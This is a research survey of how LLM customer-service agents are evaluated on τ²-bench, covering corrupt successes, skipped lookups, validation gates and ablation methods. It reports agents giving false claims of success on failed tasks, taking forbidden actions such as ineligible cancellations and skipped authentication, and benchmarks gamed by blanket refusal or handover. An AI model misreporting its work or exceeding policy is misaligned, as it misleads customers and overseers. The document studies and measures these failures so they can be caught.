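In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report a much higher share. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions, then has a model grade recorded conversations against those rules. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench conversations. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 conversations with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

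Many of the violations were minor. The benchmark's policy tells the agent not to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Claude broke this rule 449 times, which is 62% of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for it across successful and failed conversations. The rule has little to do with whether customers get what they are owed. In 11 more serious cases, the agent did a calculation itself instead of using the calculator tool that the policy requires.

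A conversation that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail shows how mixed the findings are. A customer had accidentally booked overlapping trips, and the agent cancelled the two duplicates she chose. AgentPex scored the conversation 85 out of 100. It flagged four messages that combined text with a call, remarks such as "now makes more sense" about her itinerary, and the agent's failure to fetch the bookings again after cancelling them. The requirement to fetch them again came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, so an agent can lose marks for departing from a plan it was not given.

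A simple count can also mislead when comparing models. OpenAI's o4-mini never combined text with a call, while Claude did so 449 times. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models to skip required authentication, which it did before 7 account changes. Most companies would worry more about those 7 violations.

The percentage of conversations with a violation depends on how many rules are checked, even if all the rules are equally serious. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps for the airline domain. If an agent broke each rule independently in 5% of its conversations, 26% of conversations would contain a violation with 6 rules, 84% with 36, and over 99% with all 104. Real violations aren't independent, but a longer list of rules will nearly always produce a higher percentage.

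Counting only the policy compliance errors in Cao and colleagues' data lowers the corrupt share of airline successes from 27% to 11% for GPT-5, from 38% to 15% for Kimi and from 78% to 29% for Mistral. The models stay in the same order, but each share drops by more than half. This narrower category still includes forbidden offers as well as forbidden calls. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate ignores severity, and they suggest weighting violations by risk.

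Research on coding agents runs into the same difficulty. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 runs in which an agent's patch passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes" because of problems such as blind retries or missing verification, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Another 20.2% were ideal, and the rest were sound but imperfect. About a tenth or four fifths of the passing runs were therefore flawed, depending on where one draws the line. Sahoo and colleagues fixed the lower cutoff on separate data before the main study, which prevented them from choosing it to suit the results, but the cutoff is still a convention.

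A percentage of corrupt successes therefore means little without the list of rules used to identify them. Research on validation layers benefits most from separate figures for forbidden write calls, missing consent, skipped lookups and false statements, because a different component would have to catch each one.

### Near misses

The skipped lookup is the easiest of these to define precisely. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) detects it using ToolGuard, an IBM system that turns a written policy into guard code for each write tool. The guard for `cancel_reservation`, for example, fetches the reservation to see when the customer booked it. *Near-Miss* uses the guards only to analyse finished conversations. It runs the guard for each write call, notes every lookup the guard needs, and searches the earlier part of the conversation for that lookup or for another read call that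 returned the same information.

Let L(c) be the set of lookups that the guard for write call c needs, and let R(ℓ) be the read calls that can supply the information from lookup ℓ. Then:

c lacks a required lookup if, for some ℓ in L(c), no call in R(ℓ) comes before c

If the task still ends in the correct state, the call is a near miss. The set R(ℓ) is meant to avoid penalising an agent for taking another route. For example, an agent that has just searched for available flights doesn't need to ask separately whether one of them is available.

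Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on the corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 conversations per model. Of the conversations with at least one write call, between 8.4% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17.3% (GPT-5-chat) were scored as successes but contained a near miss. GPT-5-chat also had the lowest rate of outright policy violations, at 12% of all conversations. Across the six models, the two rates had no clear relationship, so an agent with a low violation rate may still fail to check its facts.

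These percentages understate how common near misses are among successes, because the denominator includes failed conversations. Qwen2.5-72B made a write call in 144 conversations but succeeded in about 78 of its 200. Its 12 near misses are therefore at least 15% of its successful conversations with a write call.

Most often, agents moved a customer onto a flight without checking its status. The tool for that check was one of two that Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark. In other cases, the agent charged or refunded the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's profile. The researchers also describe a clinic assistant that gives discounts to members. If a patient mentions in passing that she is a Gold member, nearly every agent they tried calculates the price without looking up her membership. The price is correct if she is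 a member, but a non-member could get the discount by making the same claim.

The measurement depends heavily on the program that searches the conversation. One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations from two agents by hand and found near misses in 7% of each agent's conversations. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% because it often missed lookups that the agent had made.

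*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports the share of write calls that lack at least one required lookup, counting only calls that executed successfully in successful tasks that require a change. For an agent with no added checks, the rate was 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. Workflow guidance lowered both rates, but a verifier alone did not. A per-call rate would normally be lower than a per-conversation rate, because a conversation counts if any of its write calls is a near miss. The rates here are higher, probably because failed tasks are excluded and the guards and agents are different.

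A near miss is less dangerous if a gate does its own lookup. When the customer gives the wrong booking date, the gate finds the real one and blocks the cancellation if that date makes it ineligible, whether or not the agent checked. An agent that skips the lookup can still misinform the customer before the tool call or break a rule the gate doesn't cover.

### False success

The opposite mismatch is a false success, in which the agent says it has finished but the final state is wrong. For example, a customer leaves believing a refund is on its way, and nobody investigates until she complains. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from the public leaderboard, covering models from eight families. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed conversations by the wording of the closing message, counting phrases such as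 "successfully" or "all set" as claims of success, and "unable" or a transfer to a human as honest failures.

False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail. About a fifth of all conversations in these domains failed, so roughly one in ten ended with a false claim of success. By model, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often concluded that an action must have worked instead of checking.

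In telecom, only 3% of failures were false successes. The customer also has tools in that domain and can see whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims of success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom differs from the other domains in many other ways.

A person who labelled 200 of the failures agreed with the wording rules in 91.5% of cases. But the wording can't show whether the benchmark was right to fail the agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues found correct τ²-bench conversations that the official scorer had failed. An agent that truthfully reports success in one of those would count as a false success here.

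Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% said "success". This figure doesn't depend on the wording of a message, but it covers older models and only two agent designs. Advani excluded two other designs because they always record success, and excluded 3,120 runs that ended without a record.

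False successes and corrupt successes never overlap, because the task failed in the first group and passed in the second. A validation layer could turn a corrupt success into a false one. For example, it might block a cancellation for lack of consent, and the agent might still tell the customer that the booking is cancelled.

### Errors by the judge and the benchmark

Both the gated score and AgentPex use a language model as the judge of violations, so some of the violations may not be real. When the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden action, Cao and colleagues checked whether the agent had made a call that was missing from the reference. This check supported the judge in about 90% of 238 cases. They confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings of other kinds by hand. They also read the 131 airline cases and confirmed 124 as corrupt successes. Removing the rejected cases lowers GPT-5's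 corrupt share on the airline tasks only from 27% to 25%.

These checks measure precision, the share of reported violations that are real. They don't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations, and if it judged them leniently, it would have missed violations that a review of the reported ones can't reveal.

Even a confirmed case can contain a mistaken finding. In the upgrade case, Cao and colleagues say the agent invented the original price of $131, because the tool output showed a payment of $161. But the new fares came to $340 and the tool charged $209, a difference of $131. The agent probably had the old fare right and the new one wrong. The case is still a corrupt success, because the customer paid three times what he had agreed to.

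Advani found that language models were much worse at recognising false successes. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. None of five judge models exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even when some of them received the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a task as successful when the closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If staff could review 10% of conversations, using the classifier to select them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

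The two results are compatible. Cao and colleagues checked how often the violations the judge reported were real, while Advani tested whether a judge could distinguish false successes from true ones. A judge can be right about most of the violations it reports and still miss many others, so the corrupt shares could be too low as well as too high.

Flaws in the benchmark can also lead the judge to record a violation. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change it and then offered to book her a new flight, which the policy allows. The simulated customer accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent had no turn to make the booking. The judge recorded that the agent had failed to carry out a promised action. If the agent had booked the flight, it would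 have failed the task, because the reference outcome was an unchanged database.

The same kind of early ending can also hide a worse error. A Mistral agent quoted $1,197 for an upgrade that would have cost three passengers $3,591, and the customer accepted. The conversation stopped before the agent could make the change, so the data still matched the reference and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Without the judge, the wrong price would have gone unnoticed.

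Some reference solutions, like the one with the $150 certificate, break the policy. The airline tasks that Princeton HAL removed from its clean version include others whose reference solutions cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Mistral's listed violations include a cancellation for an ineligible reason. If that call ran and the booking stayed cancelled, the run could have earned full marks only because the reference contained the same cancellation. Researchers should therefore correct the references before they count corrupt successes, or they will blame agents for violations that the references require.

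### Tests that miss a lifted restriction

Outcome-based testing can also hide faults in the checks themselves. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied this using a standard software engineering technique: they made one small change at a time to a working system and recorded whether a set of tests produced a different result. They tested ten workflows in which several agents pass a request between them. The software allows each agent to use only some tools, so each restriction acts as a very simple validation layer.

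One workflow has an agent that answers general questions and another that books seats. If someone lifts the restriction that stops the question-answering agent from using the seat-changing tool, customers still get correct answers. An ordinary test passes unless that agent happens to change a seat during it.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted 1,084 such faults, including missing handoffs, misdirected tools and lifted restrictions. They ran each test three times on both the original and faulty versions and used the majority result. Under their safety criterion, a test set detects a fault if a call that the original workflow forbids runs in the faulty version. Only 177 of the faults could lead to such a call. The strongest of three ordinary test sets, modelled on a developer's quick checks, detected 99 of them, a rate of 0.559. A set modelled on task-success benchmarks detected 0.503, and a random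 set 0.401. The developer-style set scored higher, at 0.717, on detecting any change in which tools and agents took part.

A fourth set had a prompt for every permission, including an attempt at every forbidden call, and it detected all 177 faults. This was expected, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh used the same full set of prompts to decide which faults were detectable. The other sets' scores are only a rough guide to real practice. The researchers generated those sets with simple rules to imitate what developers do, and every agent ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

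The ordinary sets did worst on deleted restrictions, detecting only 19–28% of these faults by a change in the outcome or the sequence of steps. In these workflows, deleting a restriction doesn't by itself give the agent access to the tool, so no forbidden call follows immediately. But if a later change granted access, the restriction would no longer be there to block the call. To find out whether a rule is still in force, a developer has to include a test that tries to break it.

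## How to measure what a validation layer removes

To measure how many of an agent's failures a validation layer removes, researchers run the same agent with and without the layer and compare the failures. This is called an ablation. A test that tries to break a rule can't measure this, because it shows only whether the layer works. Even in an ablation, a layer can appear to help by chance, because of how the benchmark scores a run, or because it stops the agent from doing much at all.

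### The basic comparison

Both conditions should use the same tasks, model, policy text, simulated customer, harness (the program that runs the agent and passes its calls to the tools) and benchmark release. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that τ²-bench changed its retail scoring between October 2025 and March 2026. The newer release still checks the database, but a language model now judges some statements about the run in 40 of the tasks, replacing a search of the agent's messages for required information. Some tasks also changed but kept their old identifiers.

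Adding a layer often means wrapping the agent in new code, which could affect its behaviour even when the layer blocks nothing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested for this by running the 50 airline tasks with the standard agent and again with a wrapper whose gates were all off. The wrapper seems harmless on average, since the score was 0.36 both times, but 14 tasks changed outcome even though the model and random seed were the same. Of these, 7 succeeded only with the wrapper and 7 only without it.

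Researchers also have to decide what "without the layer" means. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studies a gateway that screens inputs for prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that an agent reads). One stage classifies borderline inputs. Switching it off changed 674 of 25,000 decisions if the borderline inputs then counted as allowed, 135 if they stayed unresolved, and 12 under the gateway's own fallback. Leaving the stage running but replacing its answers with a constant showed that those answers could affect at most 152 decisions.

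One way to measure what a validation layer removes is to run all its lookups and log its verdicts but let every call through. This isolates the effect of the verdicts and records what the layer would have blocked. In one of Im's conditions, a verifier records the problems it finds, but the write calls run anyway.

### Adding layers and removing layers

To measure several layers, a researcher can add them one at a time, or start with all of them and remove each one separately. The two methods give different answers if the layers catch some of the same failures. Suppose a check on the data removes 10 failures by itself, a check on the conversation removes 8, and both together remove 12. If the data check is added first, it removes 10 failures and the conversation check removes 2 more. In the opposite order, the conversation check removes 8 and the data check removes 4 more. Starting with both,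 removing only the data check lets 4 more failures through, and removing only the conversation check lets 2 more through. This second method credits the checks with 4 and 2 failures, and the other 6 of the 12 are credited to neither.

Layers can also depend on each other. In Im's experiment, the second gated condition sends a rejected call back to the agent for correction. The third does the same, but if the call still fails, it blocks the call and ends the conversation. Neither can work without the verifier, so only one order is possible.

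Reddy and colleagues removed each of five gates in turn from a full set. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. They conclude that the cancellation gate produces almost all of the benefit. The 2-point drop is weak evidence for this because it could be due to chance, and another gate may have caught some of the same calls.

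Averaging each layer's contribution over every possible order divides the credit more fairly. This average is the layer's Shapley value. In the example, it is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 failures for the data check and (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 for the conversation check, which add up to 12. The drawback is that k layers require 2^k configurations.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tools, memory and reflection, on question-answering tasks. None of the components was a validation layer, but the results show how much one component's effect can depend on the others. Over ten repetitions with a small Llama model, adding reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to an agent with both tools and structured reasoning made almost no difference (0.215 and 0.220), although in a single repetition it had appeared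 to raise the score by 0.054.

### An accounting of the failures that remain

The failures that remain with a layer in place fall into four groups:

- M: the layer missed a violation.
- B: the layer blocked a violation, but the agent did not recover.
- N: the layer blocked a valid call and caused a new failure.
- U: the failure never involved a violation, so the layer didn't address it.

If F is the number of failures without the layer and R is the number of tasks in which the agent recovers after a correct block, then:

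failures with the layer = M + B + N + U = F − R + N

In the invented example below, 40 of 100 tasks fail without the layer, 24 of them because of a forbidden call. For simplicity, each task contains at most one forbidden call, and no successful task contains any.

| What happens with the layer | Tasks | Result without the layer | Result with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses a forbidden call | 4 | fail | fail |
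| It blocks a forbidden call, agent does not recover | 8 | fail | fail |
| It blocks a forbidden call, agent recovers | 12 | fail | succeed |
| It blocks a valid call, agent does not recover | 3 | succeed | fail |
| It blocks a valid call, agent recovers | 2 | succeed | succeed |
| It blocks nothing, other error | 16 | fail | fail |
| It blocks nothing, no error | 55 | succeed | succeed |

Four measures follow from the table:

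- Block precision is the share of blocks that were correct: 20/25 = 80%.
- Block recall is the share of violations that the layer blocked: 20/24 = 83%.
- The recovery rate is the share of correct blocks after which the agent succeeded: 12/20 = 60%.
- The share of failures removed is (R − N)/F = (12 − 3)/40 = 22.5%.

The layer catches five of every six violations but removes less than a quarter of the failures. Catching every violation would fix only two or three more tasks if the recovery rate stayed the same. Raising the recovery rate to 90% would fix six more, so better error messages might help more than extra rules.

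In a real experiment, nobody can observe both results for the same conversation, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Comparing the two conditions gives the totals, but someone has to examine the blocked calls and read the conversations to sort the failures into groups.

To measure precision, Reddy and colleagues checked each blocked call against the task's reference solution. They counted a block as false if the reference contained the call and as correct if it did not. By this test, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The test can wrongly count a block as false when the rule is about timing. For example, a third gate blocks changes to a record the agent hasn't read, and 20 of its 90 blocks counted as false. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the reference may make the same change after looking up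 the record.

The unit of counting also matters, because an agent may repeat a forbidden call. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, which used five Qwen models, agents that received no explanation made 983 blocked calls attempting 620 distinct actions.

Recall is harder to measure, because a layer's log doesn't contain the violations it failed to recognise. *LEANGUARD* has perfect recall when measured against its own rules, since no call they forbid ever ran. But a language-model judge using the benchmark's full policy still flagged 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the guard. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements the rules don't cover.

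Definitions of recovery differ too. *LEANGUARD* counts an action as recovered only if the agent meets the missing requirement and the action then runs. If an agent correctly gives up a forbidden cancellation and tells the customer why, the action doesn't count as recovered, even though the outcome is acceptable. Its recovery rates (5.5% and 9.1% in two conditions) are therefore far lower than a rate based on task success would be.

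### Where the layer fires

A layer that blocks nothing in a run can't change its outcome. Reddy and colleagues use this to check whether a gain really comes from the layer:

total gain ≈ share of tasks where the layer fires × gain on those tasks

In the invented example, the layer fires on 25 of the 100 tasks. The number of those 25 that succeed rises from 5 (20%) without the layer to 14 (56%) with it, a gain of 36 percentage points. Across all 100 tasks, the gain is 0.25 × 36 = 9 points.

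The formula is approximate because it leaves out changes on the other tasks, which should be close to zero. In the airline experiment with GPT-4o mini, gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose by 19.2 points. This contributes 0.52 × 19.2 ≈ 10 points to the total gain of 12.4. The remaining 2.4 come from a 5-point rise on the 24 tasks where no gate fired. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from −5.0 to +14.2, so the rise may well be noise, but the total gain can include points that the layer didn't cause.

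Selection could also produce such a rise. Reddy and colleagues sorted tasks by whether a gate fired in the gated runs. If an agent proposes a forbidden cancellation only occasionally, it may by chance propose none in all five gated runs but carry one out in an ungated run. The task is then sorted into the group where no gate fired, and the layer appears to have helped. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of runs would avoid this.

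### Noise, trials and tasks

In Im's wrapper test, 14 of 50 tasks changed their result with no gate active. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, the net difference between two identical conditions has a standard deviation of √14 ≈ 3.7 tasks, or about 7.5 percentage points. With one trial per task, a gain of 10 points could easily be noise.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results still varied between runs with the model's temperature set to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word, and warns that a 3-point gain in a single run may be pure chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites data from 60,000 coding runs, in which single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

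More trials help, but trials of the same task are not independent, so Reddy and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. Each of its 20,000 rounds draws 50 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each drawn task in both conditions, and calculates the gain. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these gains.

In the first experiment, with 250 trials per condition, the interval was 4.0 to 21.2 points. A repeat with new seeds and 750 trials gave 4.1 to 21.3. Tripling the trials barely changed the interval because most of the uncertainty came from having only 50 tasks. Treating the 750 trials as independent would have given an interval of roughly 7 to 17 points, which is much too narrow.

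Testing several models and domains also creates a risk that one of the comparisons may look significant by chance. Im ran eight tests that randomly reversed the sign of each task's difference between conditions to see how often chance would produce a result as large. In one test, gates appeared to make retail results worse (p = 0.03), but correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.24.

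### Replayed calls and chosen tasks

The scorer can undo a validation layer's effect. τ²-bench reconstructs the final data by replaying the recorded calls in a fresh copy of the database, which has no validation layer. A forbidden cancellation that the layer blocked would therefore succeed in the replay, and the agent would fail the task. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by deleting blocked calls from the record before scoring, and Im avoids it by never adding them to the conversation.

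The choice of tasks can inflate the measured gain. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points on eight airline tasks picked because they had many of the target violations, compared with 12.4 points on all 50 tasks. The eight tasks make up 16% of the set, so they contributed 4.8 of the 12.4 points. The larger figure is useful for a company whose requests resemble those eight tasks, but it is a poor estimate of the gain for airline customers in general. If researchers pick tasks because the agent failed them, they need new baseline runs, since some of those failures happened by chance and would disappear even without a validation layer.

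A related problem is writing rules and testing them on the same tasks, which Reddy and colleagues acknowledge doing. Their repeat experiment used new seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it shows that the gain is stable, not that the gates would work on unfamiliar requests. A cleaner test would finalize the rules before running them on tasks their developers had never seen.

### Separating the block from the message

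A layer usually returns a reason when it rejects a call, and that explanation may help the agent more than the block does. *LEANGUARD* separates the two effects with three conditions: no guard, a guard that says only that the call did not run, and a guard that also names the broken rule and gives a hint. Average task success was 72.7%, 68.9% and 70.9%, respectively. The block alone lowered success by 3.8 points, a statistically significant loss. Adding the explanation raised it by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Explanations raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48, even though the agents attempted fewer forbidden actions overall.

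One model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored lower with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%), but the difference can't be attributed to the explanations. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without explanations, none of its calls were blocked in the run with explanations, so it never received one.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026), which concerns faulty tool results, adds a stricter control. Its generic condition keeps the same detector, timing and message format but replaces the specific reason with a fixed warning that the result may be unreliable. A study of validation layers could use a similar message to test whether agents benefit from the reason itself or only from a prompt to think again. Another useful control would state the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions, without blocking any calls. Reddy and colleagues say they did not test this.

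### Blocking every write call

Some tasks require the agent to refuse, so a validation layer can gain points by blocking everything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench, beating a GPT-4o agent on the airline tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty conversation passed 5 of 115 tasks on the official retail scorer. This is slightly below the 6% above, perhaps because a couple of the refusal tasks also require the agent to state information.

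An agent whose write calls are all blocked can still talk to the customer, so it could score higher than an agent that does nothing. If it passed all 24 refusal tasks in the τ²-bench airline set, it would score 48%. GPT-4o mini scored 42% with the four gates of Reddy and colleagues. A higher average score alone therefore doesn't show that a layer distinguishes good calls from bad ones.

The remedy is to report refusal tasks and change tasks separately. Im sorts each conversation by whether the task needed a write call and whether one ran:

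| | A write call ran | No write call ran |
|---|---|---|
| Task needs a write call | correct action | missed action |
| Task needs no write call | premature commitment | correct refusal |

A validation layer that blocks everything turns all premature commitments into correct refusals, but it also turns all correct actions into missed ones. A useful layer stops premature commitments without blocking many correct actions. The table doesn't show whether a write call had the right content, so it supplements the final-state score but can't replace it.

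Scoring rules about how a conversation ends can also favour inaction. τ²-bench awards points only if the agent or the customer ends the conversation, so an agent that resubmits a blocked call until it runs out of turns scores zero, even if the data is correct. In an extreme case, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trained a controller on truncated conversations to choose between acting and handing over to a human. Only a handover ended a conversation in a way the scorer accepted, and the controller chose it in all 6,771 decisions. The paper rightly treats this as a scoring artefact rather than evidence of caution.

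### Abstaining at random

A system that withholds some of its answers will give fewer wrong ones even if it picks them by lottery. If a share w of answers is wrong and the system withholds a share a at random, the expected share of tasks with a wrong answer is:

w × (1 − a)

The same logic applies to blocked calls. If the agents in the invented example proposed 96 write calls, 24 of them forbidden, a layer that blocked calls at random would have a precision of 25%. The invented layer's 80% precision is good because it is far above 25%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend a similar test for any stage of a layered defence, which is to replace its verdicts with random ones at the same rate and check whether the benchmark results change.

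Gurram used random abstention to test a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second failed tool call or if the answer contains a number absent from the tool results. The monitor also logs expressions of uncertainty but doesn't act on them. It uses no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per run.

With GPT-4o mini on 600 tasks, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers and reduced wrong answers from 55.8% of tasks to 32.8%. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have reduced them to 37.1%. About 19 points of the 23-point improvement therefore came from answering less often, and only about 4 came from choosing which answers to withhold.

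| Model | Answers withheld | Wrong without monitor | Wrong with monitor | Expected with random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The Qwen2.5-7B result shows why the baseline matters. The model's wrong answers fell by 24 points, the largest drop in the table, but random abstention would have done better.

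With GPT-4o mini, the agent without the monitor got 85% of the tasks wrong where the rule for errors withheld an answer. It got only 24% wrong where the rule about numbers did so, far below the overall error rate of 56%, partly because that rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented figures.

These results rely on text matching or, for Gemini, a language-model judge. Gurram also re-scored the GPT-4o mini runs with the stricter validator, which could check 475 of the tasks. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of them. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, while 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. By this measure the monitor did no better than chance, and it withheld answers on 86 of the 144 tasks that the agent got right without it. Some of the mismatch reflects variation between runs, since about 15% of labels differed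 between two identical runs of GPT-4o mini.

Much of the monitor's apparent performance also depended on a flaw in the harness, which didn't show the agent what arguments each tool expected, so the agent made many malformed calls that the rule for errors caught. When Gurram supplied the missing information, the rule fired in only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention. The rule also didn't detect well-formed calls with a wrong argument, such as a weather request for Manchester instead of London. It fired in 3.2% of runs with such an error planted and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

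## Fixed rules that check the call against current data

Gurram's monitor responded to errors that had already appeared in a tool result or an answer. A gate acts before the call runs. Reddy and colleagues tested a set of four gates on the τ²-bench airline tasks, and the gates removed about 18% of a cheap model's failures.

### The airline gates

The harness runs the four gates in a fixed order before every call. The agent receives the reason from the first gate that rejects the call.

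| Gate | Calls it examines | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | `cancel_reservation` | Cancellations that the fare, booking time, insurance or flown flights rule out |
| Baggage | `update_reservation_baggages` | Wrong charges for free bags, and forbidden removals of bags |
| Passenger count | `update_reservation_passengers` | Any change in the number of passengers |
| Read first | Every write call | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read in this session |

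The first three need only the call and the data, while the fourth also needs a log of what the agent has read. A simple version of the cancellation gate could look like this:

```python
def cancellation_gate(args, db, now):
    r = db.reservations[args["reservation_id"]]
    if any(flight.flown for flight in r.flights):
        return reject("part of the trip has been flown")
    if (r.cabin == "business" or r.insurance
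            or r.cancelled_by_airline
            or now - r.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)):
        return allow()
    return reject("no cancellation condition is met")
```

H7K2QD, the uninsured economy ticket from the earlier example, has no flown flights and meets none of the four conditions, so the code reaches its last line and rejects the call.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) encodes the same policy in Datalog, a logic programming language. One rule prohibits cancelling partly flown trips, and another prohibits cancelling bookings that meet none of the four conditions. The insurance condition requires the customer's reason for cancelling to be health or weather. The simple gate above can't check the reason, so it has to either allow every insured cancellation or block them all.

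A gate is most useful when the customer gives the agent false information. In task 48, the customer says she booked that morning, but the record shows she booked 13 days earlier. With the gates, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed this task in 16 of 16 attempts across several settings, while no condition without them had more than 1 pass in 16 attempts.

An agent can refuse in this task without a gate if it checks the reservation, which contains the true date, and trusts the record over the customer. In SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of a policy-enforcement tool, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the same task in all five attempts with the policy only in its instructions. Reddy and colleagues argue that more forceful instructions could not have fixed the task, because the model already has the rule and the customer misleads it about the facts, but that claim is probably too strong.

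### How many failures the gates removed

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on all 50 airline tasks, five times each, with and without the gates. Its success rate rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them. In the repeat with new random seeds, the gain was 12.3 points, compared with 12.4 originally. GPT-5.2's success rate also rose, from 61.2% to 71.6%.

| Experiment | Failures without gates | Failures with gates | Share of failures removed |
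|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original | 176 of 250 | 145 of 250 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, new seeds | 519 of 750 | 427 of 750 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 of 250 | 71 of 250 | 27% |

More than four fifths of GPT-4o mini's failures remained. Applying the 78% share of silent failures to the original experiment gives about 137 silent failures, but the total number of failures fell by only 31. Many silent failures are unrelated to the four rules.

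Blocking a forbidden call also doesn't complete the customer's request. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, GPT-4o mini failed 112 of 130 attempts without the gates and 87 with them. The other 58 failures with the gates occurred on tasks where no gate fired.

The gates had a larger effect on consistency, raising GPT-4o mini's pass^5 from 8.0% to 26.0%. An agent may reject a customer's false story in one conversation and accept it in the next, but a gate always returns the same result for the same call and data. A larger set of six gates raised single-attempt success to 46.0%, equivalent to removing 23% of the failures. Reddy and colleagues present that set as an upper bound and kept the four-gate set as their main result.

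GPT-5.2 also proposed calls that the gates rejected, in 43 of its 250 conversations. On the 18 tasks where this happened, its failures fell by half, from 60 of 90 attempts to 30. GPT-4o mini's failures fell by only 22% on the tasks where gates rejected its calls, so the stronger model may be better at finding another way to complete the task after a rejection. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

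### Which gates helped

The audit of individual gates covered the four above and a fifth candidate, which blocked forbidden changes to basic-economy tickets. The table gives the audit's full results and the effect of removing each gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision | Change in success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
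| Read first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate, which Reddy and colleagues credit with nearly all of the gain, made half of all the blocks.

The removal results are much less reliable than the precision figures. Removing the passenger-count gate supposedly raised success by 4 points, although all nine of its blocks were correct. If each configuration ran 250 times, as in the main experiment, 4 points would be ten conversations, which is more than the gate blocked in total. Much of the last column is therefore probably noise.

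Reddy and colleagues don't explain why the baggage gate was wrong so often. To check a baggage charge, a gate must calculate the free allowance from the cabin and the customer's membership level, which leaves more room for mistakes than comparing a booking date with the current time. A faulty gate can do real damage because it repeats the same wrong decision every time the situation arises.

### How a fixed rule goes wrong

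Writing the rules by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to generate them from the policy text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to propose rules and ordinary code to check whether each one can work. The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first. One candidate rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

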